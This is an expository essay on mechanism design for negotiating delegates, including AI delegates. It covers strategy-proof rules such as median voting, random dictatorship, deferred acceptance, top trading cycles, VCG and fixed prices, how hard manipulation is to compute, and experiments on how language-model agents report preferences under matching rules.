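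Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, calls a strategy *dominant* if it does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other parties do. A game form is *straightforward* if every party has a dominant strategy for every preference ordering it might hold. By Gibbard's theorem, every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes is dictatorial.

A conversation between two delegates is a game form, in which a strategy is a complete plan for what to say, offer and accept after every possible exchange. If each delegate can refuse any deal, neither is a dictator. So if at least two deals are possible besides no deal, at least one delegate has no dominant strategy for some preferences its principal might hold. A principal with those preferences can't give its delegate instructions that are best against every counterpart. The theorem doesn't cover procedures that use chance, but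 it still applies when a delegate is a language model that samples its replies at random, because that randomness is part of the delegate's strategy and not of the procedure.

The theorem's standard is high, because a strategy must be best whatever the other side does. Under the revelation principle, honesty only has to be a best reply to honesty. Most of the rules below meet the higher standard by dropping one of the theorem's assumptions.

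### Offering only two options

With two options, a strategy-proof rule is easy to find. Bonanno lists all sixteen rules for two parties and two options. Four of them pick an option whenever both parties report preferring it, and two of those four are dictatorships. The other two keep one option as the default and switch only if both parties report preferring the other. With more parties, a majority vote is also strategy-proof. Truthful reporting is best under these rules because reporting a preference for an option never makes that option less likely to be chosen.

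The drawback of limiting a vote to two options is that somebody has to choose them. A vote between "this deal" and "no deal" is strategy-proof on its own. But if a mediator drew up the deal from the delegates' earlier reports, the whole procedure has more than two possible outcomes, and a delegate may gain by lying in those reports.

Delegates could also settle a contract with many optional clauses by voting on each clause separately. According to the textbook chapter *Aggregation*, this works only if preferences are *separable*, meaning that whether a party wants a clause doesn't depend on which other clauses are in the contract. The chapter also notes that the outcome is generally not efficient.

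Clause-by-clause voting rules out trades in which each side accepts a clause it dislikes to get one it values more. Suppose one clause is worth 3 to Ada and −1 to Ben, while another is worth 3 to Ben and −1 to Ada. If each clause needs both votes, both fail and each side gets 0. Accepting both would have given each side 2.

### The median rule

The options on some issues have a natural order, as with a delivery date, a budget or the length of a contract. A principal's preferences are *single-peaked* if the principal has one favourite option and, on each side of it, prefers closer options to farther ones.

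Suppose Ada wants delivery on day 10 of the month and Ben wants it on day 24. If the rule took the average, delivery would be on day 17. But Ada's delegate could claim she wants day 1, which would move the average to 12.5.

The *median rule* takes the middle report instead. With two delegates, the designer adds one fixed vote in advance, say for day 15. If the delegates report 10 and 24, the median is 15. If Ada's delegate claims day 1 instead of day 10, the median is still 15. If it claims day 18, the median moves to 18, which is further from what Ada wants. A false report can only leave the result unchanged or make it worse for her. If both principals want a late date, such as 18 and 24, the median is 18, so the fixed vote doesn't override them.

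*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) showed that when each of n parties reports only its favourite point, every efficient and strategy-proof rule that treats the parties alike takes the median of the n reports together with at most n − 1 fixed votes. According to the survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), later work removed the condition that parties report only their favourites. With two delegates, the designer therefore decides only where to put one fixed vote. The survey also notes that no group can gain by lying together under these rules.

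*Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) describes a wider family of rules that a designer can use to favour one side. For instance, the fixed vote could be day 12 when Ada wants the earlier date and day 18 when Ben does. Both settings help Ada, and honesty is still best for both delegates.

The guarantee depends on preferences being single-peaked. Suppose Ada has a trade fair in the middle of the month, so she likes day 10 best, day 20 second and day 15 least. An honest report gives her day 15. If her delegate claims day 20 instead, the median of 20, 24 and 15 is day 20, which she prefers. The survey gives a simple test for such cases: no principal should rank an option below options on both sides of it. For a given order of five options, only 16 of the 120 possible rankings pass.

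Which rules are strategy-proof also depends on the shape of the set of options. Schummer and Vohra (2001), in *Strategy-proof Location on a Network*, found that median rules also work when the options form a branching tree. If the options form a loop, as starting times around a 24-hour clock do, any strategy-proof rule that leaves every option possible gives some party a degree of decisive power.

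*New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) covers separable preferences over several ordered issues, where the designer can apply a median rule to each issue. This again rules out trades between issues, and it ignores how strongly anyone feels. But each delegate discloses only one number per issue, so less can leak than from a full ranking.

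### Deciding by lot

Another option is *random dictatorship*, in which the mediator draws one delegate's report at random and carries out the first choice it lists. A delegate's report matters only if the mediator draws it, and in that case a truthful report gets the principal its first choice.

Suppose Ada and Ben have to share one of three workshops, x, y or z. Ada values them at 10, 9 and 2, and Ben at 2, 9 and 10. Random dictatorship selects x or z with equal probability, so each has an expected value of 6. Workshop y would give each of them 9 for certain, but the rule never selects it because it is nobody's first choice.

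Gibbard's 1977 paper describes another truthful scheme, in which the mediator draws two options at random and the parties vote between them. If a coin toss breaks ties, each of the three workshops has a one-in-three chance of being chosen and each side expects 7. But the draw can leave out an option that everyone prefers to the one selected.

Gibbard proved that no rule can do much better if parties submit rankings. Every strategy-proof rule that uses chance is a lottery over two kinds of rules: those in which only one party's report counts, and those that can select only from two fixed options. If there are at least three options and the rule must never select one that everyone ranks below another, it must pick a party by lottery and select that party's top choice. Gibbard calls the examples "unattractive". They may still be acceptable for small, frequent decisions, where luck evens out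 over time.

### Taking turns

Dictatorship is much less harsh when the mediator is handing out separate items and each principal cares only about its own share. Under *random serial dictatorship*, the mediator draws the parties in random order and gives each in turn its favourite remaining item. A party's report can't change which items remain when its turn comes, so it does best by reporting honestly. The first party doesn't care how the others divide the rest, so they still have a real choice.

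A version of this works for Ada's and Ben's machines. Each delegate reports a ranking and the mediator tosses a coin. The winner gets its favourite machine and the other side gets the remaining two. If Ada wins, she gets A, worth 3 points to her, and Ben gets B and C, worth 5 to him. If Ben wins, he gets C and she gets A and B. Each side gets 4 points on average, the same as under the equal-points rule with honest reports.

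Ada and Ben don't need the coin because they can divide the machine time. Ada can choose first for half of the period and Ben for the other half. Ada then has machine A throughout and B half the time, which is the honest split. If her delegate copied Ben's ordering, as in the fixed-pie lie, she would be worse off because she would get C instead of A in the half when she chooses first.

This turn-taking rule doesn't always do so well. If Ben's ordering were A, C, B, both would want A first, and each would get 3 points, compared with 3.5 under the equal-points rule with honest reports. Averaged over the six orderings Ben might have, Ada gets 3.5 points from taking turns, 3.6 from the equal-points rule with honest reports, and 3 from an even split of every machine. In this small problem, using turn-taking to make truthful reports the best reports therefore loses a sixth of the average gain from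 disclosure.

Each side must have only one turn in each half. Suppose they pick single machines in the order Ada, Ben, Ada, and Ben's ordering is B, C, A. If Ada takes A first, Ben takes B, and she ends up with A and C, worth 4 points. If she takes B first, Ben takes C, and she ends up with A and B, worth 5 points.

### Matching and swapping

Two well-known procedures extend the idea to larger groups. *Deferred acceptance*, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, pairs parties from two sides, such as firms and suppliers. Each firm proposes to its favourite supplier. Each supplier provisionally keeps the best proposal it has received and rejects the rest. Rejected firms propose to their next choice, and this continues until every firm either has a provisional match or has no suppliers left to propose to. The matches then become final.

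Honesty is best for the firms. A rejected firm can still propose to its later choices, so it has no reason to skip its favourite. Suppliers, however, can sometimes gain by misreporting. Suppose firm 1 prefers supplier 1 and firm 2 prefers supplier 2, but supplier 1 prefers firm 2 and supplier 2 prefers firm 1. With honest reports, both firms get their first choice and both suppliers their second. Now suppose supplier 1's delegate claims that it would rather have no contract than one with firm 1. Firm 1 then proposes to supplier 2, which drops firm 2 and accepts firm 1. Firm 2 then proposes to supplier 1, and both suppliers get their first choice. A designer who uses this procedure has to decide which side's honesty matters more and let that side propose, which also gives it the better matches.

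*Top trading cycles* suits parties who each own one item. Each party points to the owner of the item it likes best. The pointing must form at least one closed loop, which may be a single party pointing to itself. The parties in the loop trade and leave, and the others repeat the process with the remaining items.

Suppose Ada has a morning slot on a machine, Ben an afternoon slot and Cleo an evening slot. Ada and Cleo both want the afternoon most, and Ben wants the evening. Ben and Cleo point to each other and swap, and Ada keeps the morning. Ada could not have prevented this swap by reporting different preferences. More generally, anything a party could obtain in one round stays available until that party leaves, so the party loses nothing by asking for its favourite first.

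This procedure never leaves anyone worse off than before. It guarantees that truthful reports are best when each party has one item to trade, but not when parties trade bundles. With only two parties, it is a swap that happens if both want it, which is one of the two-option rules.

### Making each side pay for its influence

If money can change hands, a rule can take account of how strongly each side feels. Under the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule*, named after three economists, each delegate reports what every option is worth to its principal in money. The mediator selects the option x* with the highest total reported value. Each party i then pays for the loss that its presence causes the others:

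payment of i = (highest total the others could have had without i) − (total the others get from x*)

The first term doesn't depend on i's own report, so apart from that fixed amount, i's payoff is its own true value of x* plus the reported value of x* to everyone else. If i reports honestly, the mediator maximises exactly this sum, so no lie can do better. The simplest case is the second-price auction, where the winner pays what the item was worth to the next-highest bidder.

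In the three-workshop example, with values now in hundreds of dollars, workshop y has the highest total, 18. Without Ada, Ben would have had z, worth 10 to him, and he now gets 9, so Ada pays 1. Ben also pays 1, and each is left with 8. If Ada's delegate claimed that x was worth 20 to her, the mediator would select x. Ada would then pay 8, because Ben would get 2 instead of 10. Since x is actually worth 10 to her, she would be left with 2.

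The rule finds the efficient option, but it has several drawbacks:

- Delegates must disclose amounts of money, which reveal more than an ordering.
- The payments have to go to an outsider. If Ben received Ada's payment, his delegate could gain by exaggerating how much he wanted z.
- Two delegates who lie together can cheat it. If both claim that y is worth 30, neither pays anything.
- In a sale it loses money. In the earlier sale with limits of $1,000 and $700, the buyer pays $700 and the seller receives $1,000.

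The mediator has to cover the $300 shortfall. *Bulow-Klemperer-Style Results* (2019) describes the same problem for two-party trade in general, where the rule achieves the highest possible welfare but runs a deficit.

### One buyer and one seller

Perhaps a cleverer rule could avoid the deficit. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that none can, even if honesty only has to be an equilibrium. Their theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one object. The two values are independent of each other, each trader knows only its own, and each value can fall anywhere in some range. If the two ranges overlap, no rule without an outside subsidy can satisfy all three of these conditions:

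- Each trader does best by being honest if the other is honest.
- Each trader expects at least as much from taking part as from staying away, whatever its own value.
- The sale takes place exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments help to explain why. The sale needs both traders, so each of them contributes the whole gain. To make both honest, the rule gives each of them the whole gain, so it pays out twice what the sale produces. An entry fee could cover the difference, but a buyer with a low value or a seller with a high one expects little from trading and would stay away. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention earlier rules by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet that achieve honest reports and efficient trade without a subsidy, but under them some traders expect to lose by taking part.

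Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The smallest subsidy that would make fully efficient trade possible is then 1/6, which equals the entire expected gain from trade, so it is hardly worth paying.

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a simple procedure for this case. Buyer and seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two. Both have a reason to shade their prices, and in one equilibrium they use these formulas:

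- A seller with value s asks for (2/3)s + 1/4.
- A buyer with value b offers (2/3)b + 1/12.

The offer reaches the asking price only when the buyer's value b exceeds the seller's value s by at least 1/4. For example, a seller with a value of 0.3 asks for 0.45. A buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, and the two trade at about 0.47. A buyer with a value of 0.5 offers only about 0.42, so there is no sale, although a price of 0.4 would have benefited both.

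This happens in 7 out of every 16 cases where a sale would have helped both sides. But these are the cases with the least to gain, so the traders still keep 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure in which traders are free to walk away can do better for these values. By the revelation principle, a mediator who does the shading for both sides can reach the same result from honest reports.

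The 84% figure overstates how well the procedure performs. The procedure has many equilibria, and the traders may not settle on this one. *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 1989) also shows that, for most beliefs the traders might have about each other's values, the equilibria it studies are inefficient even by the more modest standard of what is achievable with private information.

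If a designer wants honesty to be each side's best strategy whatever the other side does, essentially the only option left is a price fixed in advance. Kang, Pernice and Vondrák (2021), in *Fixed-Price Approximations in Bilateral Trade*, credit this result to Hagerty and Rogerson. The sale takes place if both sides accept the price, and since neither can change it, neither has a reason to lie. Taking the median of the buyer's vote, the seller's vote and a fixed vote would also produce a fixed price, because the buyer wants the lowest possible price and the seller the highest, so the fixed vote is always the median.

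| Rule, for values spread evenly from 0 to 1 | When is honesty best? | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves with a subsidy | Whatever the other side reports | 100% |
| Sealed prices, halfway split | Not in general, because both sides shade | 84% |
| Mediator who shades for both | If the other side is honest | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | Whatever the other side reports | 75% |

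The designer has to set the price without using the delegates' reports, for example by using records of earlier sales. Kang and colleagues report that if both values come from the same distribution, a price equal to its average keeps at least half of the possible gains. If the distributions differ, no fixed price guarantees any particular share in every case. But a fixed price can still keep at least half of the gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value (McAfee 2007, *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*).

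Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem also has limits that a designer can use, because it requires that values can fall anywhere in a range. In their counterexample, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. The only worthwhile sale is between a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3, and a fixed price of 2 allows it.

More traders also reduce misreporting. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction*, show that in a sealed-bid market with m traders on each side, the gap between a trader's bid and its true value shrinks at least in proportion to 1/m. Going from one trader on each side to ten cuts the upper bound on this gap to about a tenth. More objects make the problem harder to describe. With two assets instead of one, each agent's private information takes three numbers in Figueroa and Skreta's (2026) *Efficient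 Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*.

### Which rules are available

The table sorts the rules by the kind of negotiation. "Always" means that honesty is best whatever the others report.

| What the parties are deciding | Parties | Money? | Rule | When is honesty best? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two options | Any number | No | Majority, or a default unless both object | Always | Someone must choose the two options |
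| Several yes-or-no clauses, separable | Any number | No | A vote on each clause | Always | No trades between clauses |
| A point on a line, single-peaked | Any number | No | Median with fixed votes | Always | Ignores strength of preference |
| One of three or more options, any ranking possible | Any number | No | Random dictatorship or a random pair | Always | Misses compromises or picks poor options |
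| Who gets which items | Any number | No | Serial dictatorship, one turn each | Always | Misses some trades |
| Swaps of one item each | Three or more | No | Top trading cycles | Always | Doesn't extend to bundles |
| Who works with whom | Several on each side | No | Deferred acceptance | Always, for the proposing side | The other side can gain by lying |
| Any set of options with money values | Any number | Yes, paid to an outsider | Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | Always | Reveals amounts, and loses money on sales |
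| The sale of one object | Two | Yes | Fixed price | Always | Misses sales on either side of the price |
| The sale of one object | Two | Yes | Mediator who shades for both | If the other side is honest | Misses sales with small gains, and needs known beliefs |
| Sales of similar objects | Many on each side | Yes | Sealed-bid market | Nearly, in large markets | Needs many traders |

Real contracts often combine rules from several rows. Suppose two firms have to agree on a price, a delivery date and an optional warranty. They could fix the price in advance, take the median for the date and include the warranty only if both want it. If each firm's preferences on one issue don't depend on the others, neither delegate can gain by lying about the date or the warranty. Each firm can still refuse the contract at the end, but this may lead a delegate to misreport the date to keep the other firm from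 walking away.

The separate rules also can't make the trade the firms may want most, such as a higher price for earlier delivery. To make that trade, the firms need either payments based on reported money values, which bring a deficit or outside payments, or a manipulable rule whose lies are hard enough to find or small enough to tolerate.

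## Judging manipulable rules when the agents are capable

Designers often defend a manipulable rule by arguing that few participants will be able to exploit it. Finding a good lie may take too much computing or require knowledge that participants lack, or a single lie may make little difference among thousands of other reports. But in every negotiation, a delegate can run code and use everything the protocol shows it, so designers have to check whether these arguments still hold.

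### Computational difficulty

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, asked how hard it is to find a successful lie when the liar already knows every other ballot. It is easy under many common rules. The liar gives first place to the option it wants to win, then fills each lower place with any remaining option that can go there without stopping the favourite from winning. If no remaining option fits, no ballot can make the favourite win. They proved that this procedure finds a successful ballot whenever one exists under the Borda count, plurality voting and some rules based on pairwise contests.

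In the earlier vote on four suppliers, Ben's and Cleo's honest ballots give b 6 points, a 4 points, and c and d 1 point each. Ada's delegate puts a first, which brings a to 7. It can't put b second, because b would reach 8, so it puts c second. Putting b third would tie it with a, so the delegate puts d third and b last. The resulting ballot is a, c, d, b, the same lie as before.

The procedure fails for a rule called second-order Copeland. It compares each pair of options by majority vote and scores each option by its wins minus its losses. If options tie, the winner is the one whose defeated rivals have the highest total score. Chess federations break tournament ties in much the same way. Moving a favourite up the ballot can also help a competitor under this rule, so the liar can't fill in the places one at a time. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that finding a successful ballot is *NP-complete*.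 No known method for solving such problems avoids explosive growth in computing time as they get larger.

Most negotiations are too small for this growth to matter. Five options have only 120 orderings, and a computer can try them all in a fraction of a second. Ten options have about 3.6 million, still a manageable number. Exhaustive search only becomes slow at around fifteen options, which have about 1.3 trillion orderings. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang, in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, point out that earlier work on hardness had assumed unlimited numbers of voters and candidates.

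*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that uses exhaustive search to judge how language models vote. A model receives its own preferences, the other ballots and the voting rule, and then votes. A program tries every ballot the model could have cast and checks whether the model found a profitable lie, missed one, or lied when there was nothing to gain. The design has 600 elections, but the paper reports baselines and no scores for models. A delegate that can run code can use the same search to find a profitable lie, without having to reason its way to one.

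NP-completeness also describes only the worst cases, so a rule could be hard to manipulate in a few situations and easy in most. Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*, explain why attempts to design a rule that is usually hard had failed. Manipulation is easy when the liars can make either of exactly two options win, and ranking one first and the other last doesn't make the last-ranked one win. The liars only have to find those two options and rank the one they prefer first and the other last. A rule can't be usually hard to manipulate if such situations are common among the manipulable ones, and experiments suggested that they are common under the standard voting rules.

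Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, proved a more general but weaker result. They consider rules that treat all options alike, with n voters and at least four options. If voters' rankings are random, the probability that someone can gain by lying is at least

10⁻⁴ × ε² × n⁻³ × q⁻³⁰

where q is the number of options and ε measures how far the rule is from a dictatorship. This bound shrinks slowly enough as n and q grow to rule out hiding manipulation completely behind computational hardness. But for three voters and four options it is below 10⁻²³, so it says almost nothing about how often lies pay in a small vote. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) adds that only a small share of voters may be able to find a successful lie. For a small vote, exhaustive search settles the matter better than either theorem.

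### Not knowing the other reports

A lie that helps when the other participants report one set of preferences often hurts when they report another. Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, use this to measure how well a rule resists manipulation by participants who avoid all risk. They call a lie *safe* if it can never leave the liar worse off than honesty, and *profitable* if it sometimes leaves the liar better off. A rule's *RAT-degree* (RAT stands for "risk-avoiding truthful") is the smallest number of other participants whose reports someone must know to have a lie that is both safe and profitable. If knowing every other participant's report is not enough, the degree is n, the total number of participants, and the rule is strategy-proof.

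| Rule | RAT-degree with n participants |
|---|---|
| Auction where the winner pays its own bid | 0 |
| The same auction with a percentage discount | 1 |
| Boston mechanism | At most 2 |
| Deferred acceptance | Between 1 and 3 |
| Plurality voting | About n/2 |
| Auction where the winner pays a weighted average of the top two bids | n − 1 |
| Auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid | n |

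In the first auction, an honest winner gains nothing, so bidding slightly below the true value is always safe. With a discount, an honest winner makes a profit, which a bidder risks losing by bidding low. The figure for deferred acceptance applies to the side that receives proposals, since the proposing side has no reason to lie.

The *Boston mechanism*, which Boston once used to assign pupils to public schools, works like deferred acceptance except that every acceptance is immediately final. Suppose a pupil likes school 1 best and school 2 next. She knows that another pupil also ranks school 1 first and that school 1 gives that pupil priority over her, so she can't get into school 1. If she lists it first, school 2 may fill its only place before she applies there. She loses nothing by listing school 2 first, and doing so may get her into it. She needs to know only two reports, the other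 pupil's and school 1's, however many pupils and schools take part.

This weakness can destroy the mechanism's advantages. Ortega (2025), in *A Note on the Strategic Vulnerability of the Boston Mechanism*, studies large markets with random preferences and priorities. If everyone is honest, about 63% of students get their first choice, compared with 50% under serial dictatorship. If students know each other's preferences and respond strategically, the share falls towards zero as the market grows. With 1,000 students, the average student gets their 7th choice under honesty but their 145th in the worst equilibrium. The harm is much smaller in the best equilibrium, where the average rank grows with market size at about the same rate as under honesty.

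When two delegates negotiate, a manipulable rule can't have a RAT-degree above 1, because there is only one other report to know. The equal-points rule for Ada's and Ben's machines reaches this maximum if the program halves every machine when the reports match. Each of the five lies Ada's delegate could tell would then lose points against at least one of Ben's possible orderings.

Exchanging orderings before the decision removes this protection. Without seeing Ben's ordering, Ada's delegate does best on average by being honest, which earns her 3.6 points. If it can read Ben's honest ordering first, it can gain her 0.2 points by misreporting in three of the six cases and be honest in the others, which raises her average to 3.7 without any risk. A protocol that relies on the delegates not knowing each other's orderings therefore has to collect both reports before showing either to the other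 side.

Even then, the RAT-degree assumes that participants never take risks. A delegate that maximises its principal's average result will lie if it is confident enough about the other side's preferences. Overstating machine B either gains Ada 0.2 points or loses her at most 0.5, so the lie improves her result on average once her delegate is more than about 71% sure that Ben ranks A last. An earlier deal or a public statement could easily make it that sure.

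Hartman and colleagues suggest making manipulation somewhat risky again. A voting system could usually apply plurality but occasionally use random dictatorship, so that naming a false favourite would never be safe. A mediator could likewise sometimes replace the equal-points rule with the turn-taking rule. If Ben's ordering is C, B, A, then by reporting B, A, C, Ada gains 0.2 points under the equal-points rule but loses 0.5 under turn-taking. Using turn-taking at least two times in seven would remove her average gain. But if Ben's ordering is C, A, B, Ada's best lie is A, C, B, which keeps her true first choice on top. She never loses points for this lie under turn-taking, because that rule uses only first choices.

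### Large numbers of participants

In a big enough group, one report may have almost no effect. In the earlier example of averaging two delivery dates, Ada's delegate moved the result by 4.5 days by lying. With 100 delegates, the same lie would move it by about two hours.

The economists Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish formalized this idea in 2019. They call a rule *strategy-proof in the large* if the most anyone can expect to gain by lying shrinks towards zero as the number of participants grows. The definition assumes that the others' reports are independent, and that participants know how likely each report is but not what the others will report.

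Some manipulable rules pass this test, but a large market alone doesn't guarantee that a rule will. The Boston mechanism fails because popular schools still fill up in the first round, so a pupil rejected by a popular first choice can find that her second choice is already full.

Two-party talks don't qualify under any rule that uses both reports, because each delegate supplies half of the information. This is true even for a company whose delegates hold 10,000 separate negotiations, since each one is still a two-party talk. A marketplace that sets one price for many buyers and sellers could qualify, but if most of them use the same model, their reports may not be independent. Thousands of copies could make the same misreport at once and together move the price, even though none could do so alone.

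### What language models do under five matching rules

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested how closely language-model delegates follow the predictions of matching theory. In each trial, five agents on one side of a market sought partners among five on the other. The scenarios paired job seekers with companies, students with high schools, or parents with nurseries. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 or a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

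The experiment covered deferred acceptance, random serial dictatorship, top trading cycles, the Boston mechanism and *efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance*. In ordinary deferred acceptance, a job seeker may temporarily hold a place at a company, causing the company to reject someone else, and then lose the place anyway. The efficiency-adjusted version finds these "interrupters", removes the company from their lists and runs the procedure again. This can improve other job seekers' matches without changing the interrupter's own, but the change makes the rule manipulable.

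Hoshino and colleagues used five sets of preferences, which they call profiles:

| Profile | Priorities on the receiving side | Interrupters? | Can a lie pay under the adjusted rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the same | No | No |
| 2 | Different | No | No |
| 3 | Different | Yes | No |
| 4 | Different | No | Yes |
| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes |

The experiment had 100 trials for each combination of rule, scenario, profile and model, or 15,000 trials across the five rules. Each proposing agent saw everyone's true preferences and a description of the rule, then submitted one ranking. Full information is the hardest setting for honesty, because no agent stays truthful merely for lack of knowledge about the others' preferences. A report counted as truthful only if it matched the agent's true ranking exactly, so even a harmless change near the bottom counted as a lie.

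| Rule | Strategy-proof for proposers? | Truthful reports by models | Truthful reports by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% (profiles 4 and 5) | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | No | 87% (profiles 4 and 5) | About 70% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70–90% with Gemini, higher with GPT-5.2 | 56–96% |
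| Boston mechanism | No | Lowest of the five | Low |

The human figures come from earlier experiments. The comparison is closest for the two versions of deferred acceptance, because Hoshino and colleagues reused the instructions and preferences from an experiment by Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten. People were more honest under the adjusted version, although it is manipulable. The models were more honest under the ordinary version, as theory predicts. They were also more honest than people under both versions.

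Under the Boston mechanism, the models often lied about their preferences. In the profiles where particular agents misreported most, those agents usually got a partner they liked at least as much as the one they would have had if everyone had been honest. A designer who adopts this mechanism for language-model delegates should therefore expect manipulation whenever the delegates know each other's preferences.

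Lies under the adjusted version often backfired, even in the two profiles where a successful lie existed. The 87% rate may therefore reflect both honesty and failed attempts at manipulation, and the experiment can't separate misunderstanding from excessive strategising. GPT-5.2 also ran with its reasoning setting at "none". A delegate that reasons for longer, or tries every ranking in code, might find the lies these agents missed.

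The paper's appendix prints the same description for ordinary deferred acceptance and the adjusted version. If the agents had read identical text, they should have been equally honest under both rules, because they submitted their rankings before the rule ran. But the difference in honesty was statistically significant in almost every condition, so the appendix most likely contains a copying error.

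Agents were also less truthful in the job market than in the two school markets, although the rules and preferences were the same. The difference was clearest with GPT-5.2. Strategy-proofness doesn't depend on whether the options are jobs or nursery places, so this is a reason not to assume that a delegate will always find the best report.

Hoshino and colleagues also let the agents negotiate freely for up to 30 rounds. They call a matching *stable* if no two parties prefer each other to their current partners. Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching in at least 86% of trials in every condition. When the program paired agents at random for each conversation, free negotiation produced one in at most 60% of trials in any condition. Agents who could choose whom to contact did better, and with GPT-5.2 in profile 2 they reached an efficient matching for the proposers 88% of the time on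 average. But this success depended heavily on the preferences.

### Obvious strategy-proofness

Honesty may have been near-perfect under random serial dictatorship because that rule is easier to understand than some other strategy-proof rules. In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard, *obvious strategy-proofness*. It requires that, at the point where honesty and a lie first lead to different actions, the worst possible result of honesty be at least as good as the best possible result of the lie. A participant can then see that honesty is best without working through what everyone else might do.

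Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo each get one of the three machines. If it is Ada's turn and all three are available, taking A gives her 3 points and any other choice gives her at most 2, so honesty is obviously best. But if the delegates submit rankings before the program draws the order, the worst result of honesty is 1 point, because Ada may be drawn last. A lie that ranks B first would earn her 2 points if she is drawn first. Honesty is still her best strategy, but it isn't obviously best in Li's sense.

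Hoshino and colleagues collected rankings in advance, so the version of random serial dictatorship they tested wasn't obviously strategy-proof. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski showed in 2018 that deferred acceptance isn't obviously strategy-proof either, yet the models were almost always honest under it. Li's standard therefore doesn't explain these results.

Hoshino and colleagues loosely suggest that simple rules work better for language models. Random serial dictatorship fits this explanation, but deferred acceptance produced more truthful reports than top trading cycles without being obviously simpler. A direct test would compare delegates that rank all the items in advance with delegates that choose from the remaining items when their turn comes.

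### Whether the models are reciting textbook advice

The results might reflect only the models' recall of textbooks. The models behaved in line with the standard textbook advice that proposers should be honest under deferred acceptance and that lying can help under the Boston mechanism. The prompts never named the rules or mentioned dominant strategies, but some agents did both in their written reasoning.

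Recitation can't be the whole explanation. Under the Boston mechanism, agents that recalled the general advice to avoid popular first choices still had to work out from the specific preferences which partner to rank first instead, and their lies usually succeeded. Top trading cycles is also a standard textbook example of a strategy-proof rule, but the models were less honest under it. Perhaps they didn't recognise the rule from its description and so had no advice to recall.

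A researcher could separate memory from calculation by changing one step of a familiar rule so that the usual advice becomes wrong. For example, the researcher could describe deferred acceptance in full but make acceptances final after the second round. A model that still reports honestly when a lie would help is probably following remembered advice. The benchmark by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues could also help, because it includes elections in which no lie would help under rules that textbooks describe as manipulable. A model that lies in those elections is relying on a general warning rather than working out the result.

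Recitation is mostly harmless, and may even help, when a designer uses a standard rule exactly as published. Hoshino and colleagues suggest publishing explanations of a rule's properties so that models can learn them. But the same approach could spread advice on exploiting a manipulable rule. Remembered advice is also a poor guide to custom rules, such as an equal-points program with its own instructions for ties.

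### Measuring the largest gain

If delegates can find the best lie, a designer should judge a rule by how much that lie gains them. One measure of this is the *incentive ratio*, which compares a delegate's best result from lying with its result from honesty. In small problems, a designer can compute it easily with the same exhaustive search a liar would run. With three machines, there are 36 pairs of true orderings and five possible lies for each side. With five issues, there are 14,400 pairs and 119 possible lies, or about 1.7 million cases per side, which a computer can also check quickly.

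For Ada and Ben, the search finds that no lie raises either side's total by more than about 5% if the program splits every machine in half when the reports match. If the program instead follows the alphabetical instruction described earlier, the largest gain is about 32%. Ada gets this gain when Ben's ordering is C, A, B and her delegate reports the same ordering, which raises her total from 3.8 to 5 points.

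The designer can then compare the loss from manipulation with the loss from using a strategy-proof rule. Suppose Ada's delegate always knows Ben's ordering and tells the best available lie, while Ben's delegate is always honest. With the halving instruction, Ben's average over his six orderings falls from 3.6 points to about 3.47. Turn-taking would give him 3.5, so he does almost as well under the manipulable rule, even against a perfect liar. With the alphabetical instruction, his average falls to about 3.08, barely more than the 3 points he would get if the program ignored both reports and halved every machine.

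## Adapting the rule to repeated negotiation

Firms often negotiate with each other repeatedly, and their delegates can keep complete records of earlier exchanges. A rule that makes honesty advantageous in a single negotiation can then fail, because the other side can use an honest report against the same principal next time. But repetition also lets the designer discourage lies by limiting how often a delegate may make each claim.

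### The ratchet effect

Suppose a buyer rents an hour of machine time from the same seller every week. The hour is either always worth 10 to the buyer or always worth 6, and only the buyer knows which. Each week the seller names a price and the buyer accepts or refuses. Once the seller knows the value is 10, it charges 10 and the buyer gains nothing. If the seller thinks the value is 6, it charges 6, so a buyer with a value of 10 gains 4 each week it passes for a low-value buyer.

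In the first week, the seller looks for a price that only a high-value buyer would accept. Accepting gives that buyer 10 minus the price now and nothing later. Refusing gives it nothing now and 4 in every later week. It therefore reveals itself only if

10 − price ≥ 4 × number of later weeks

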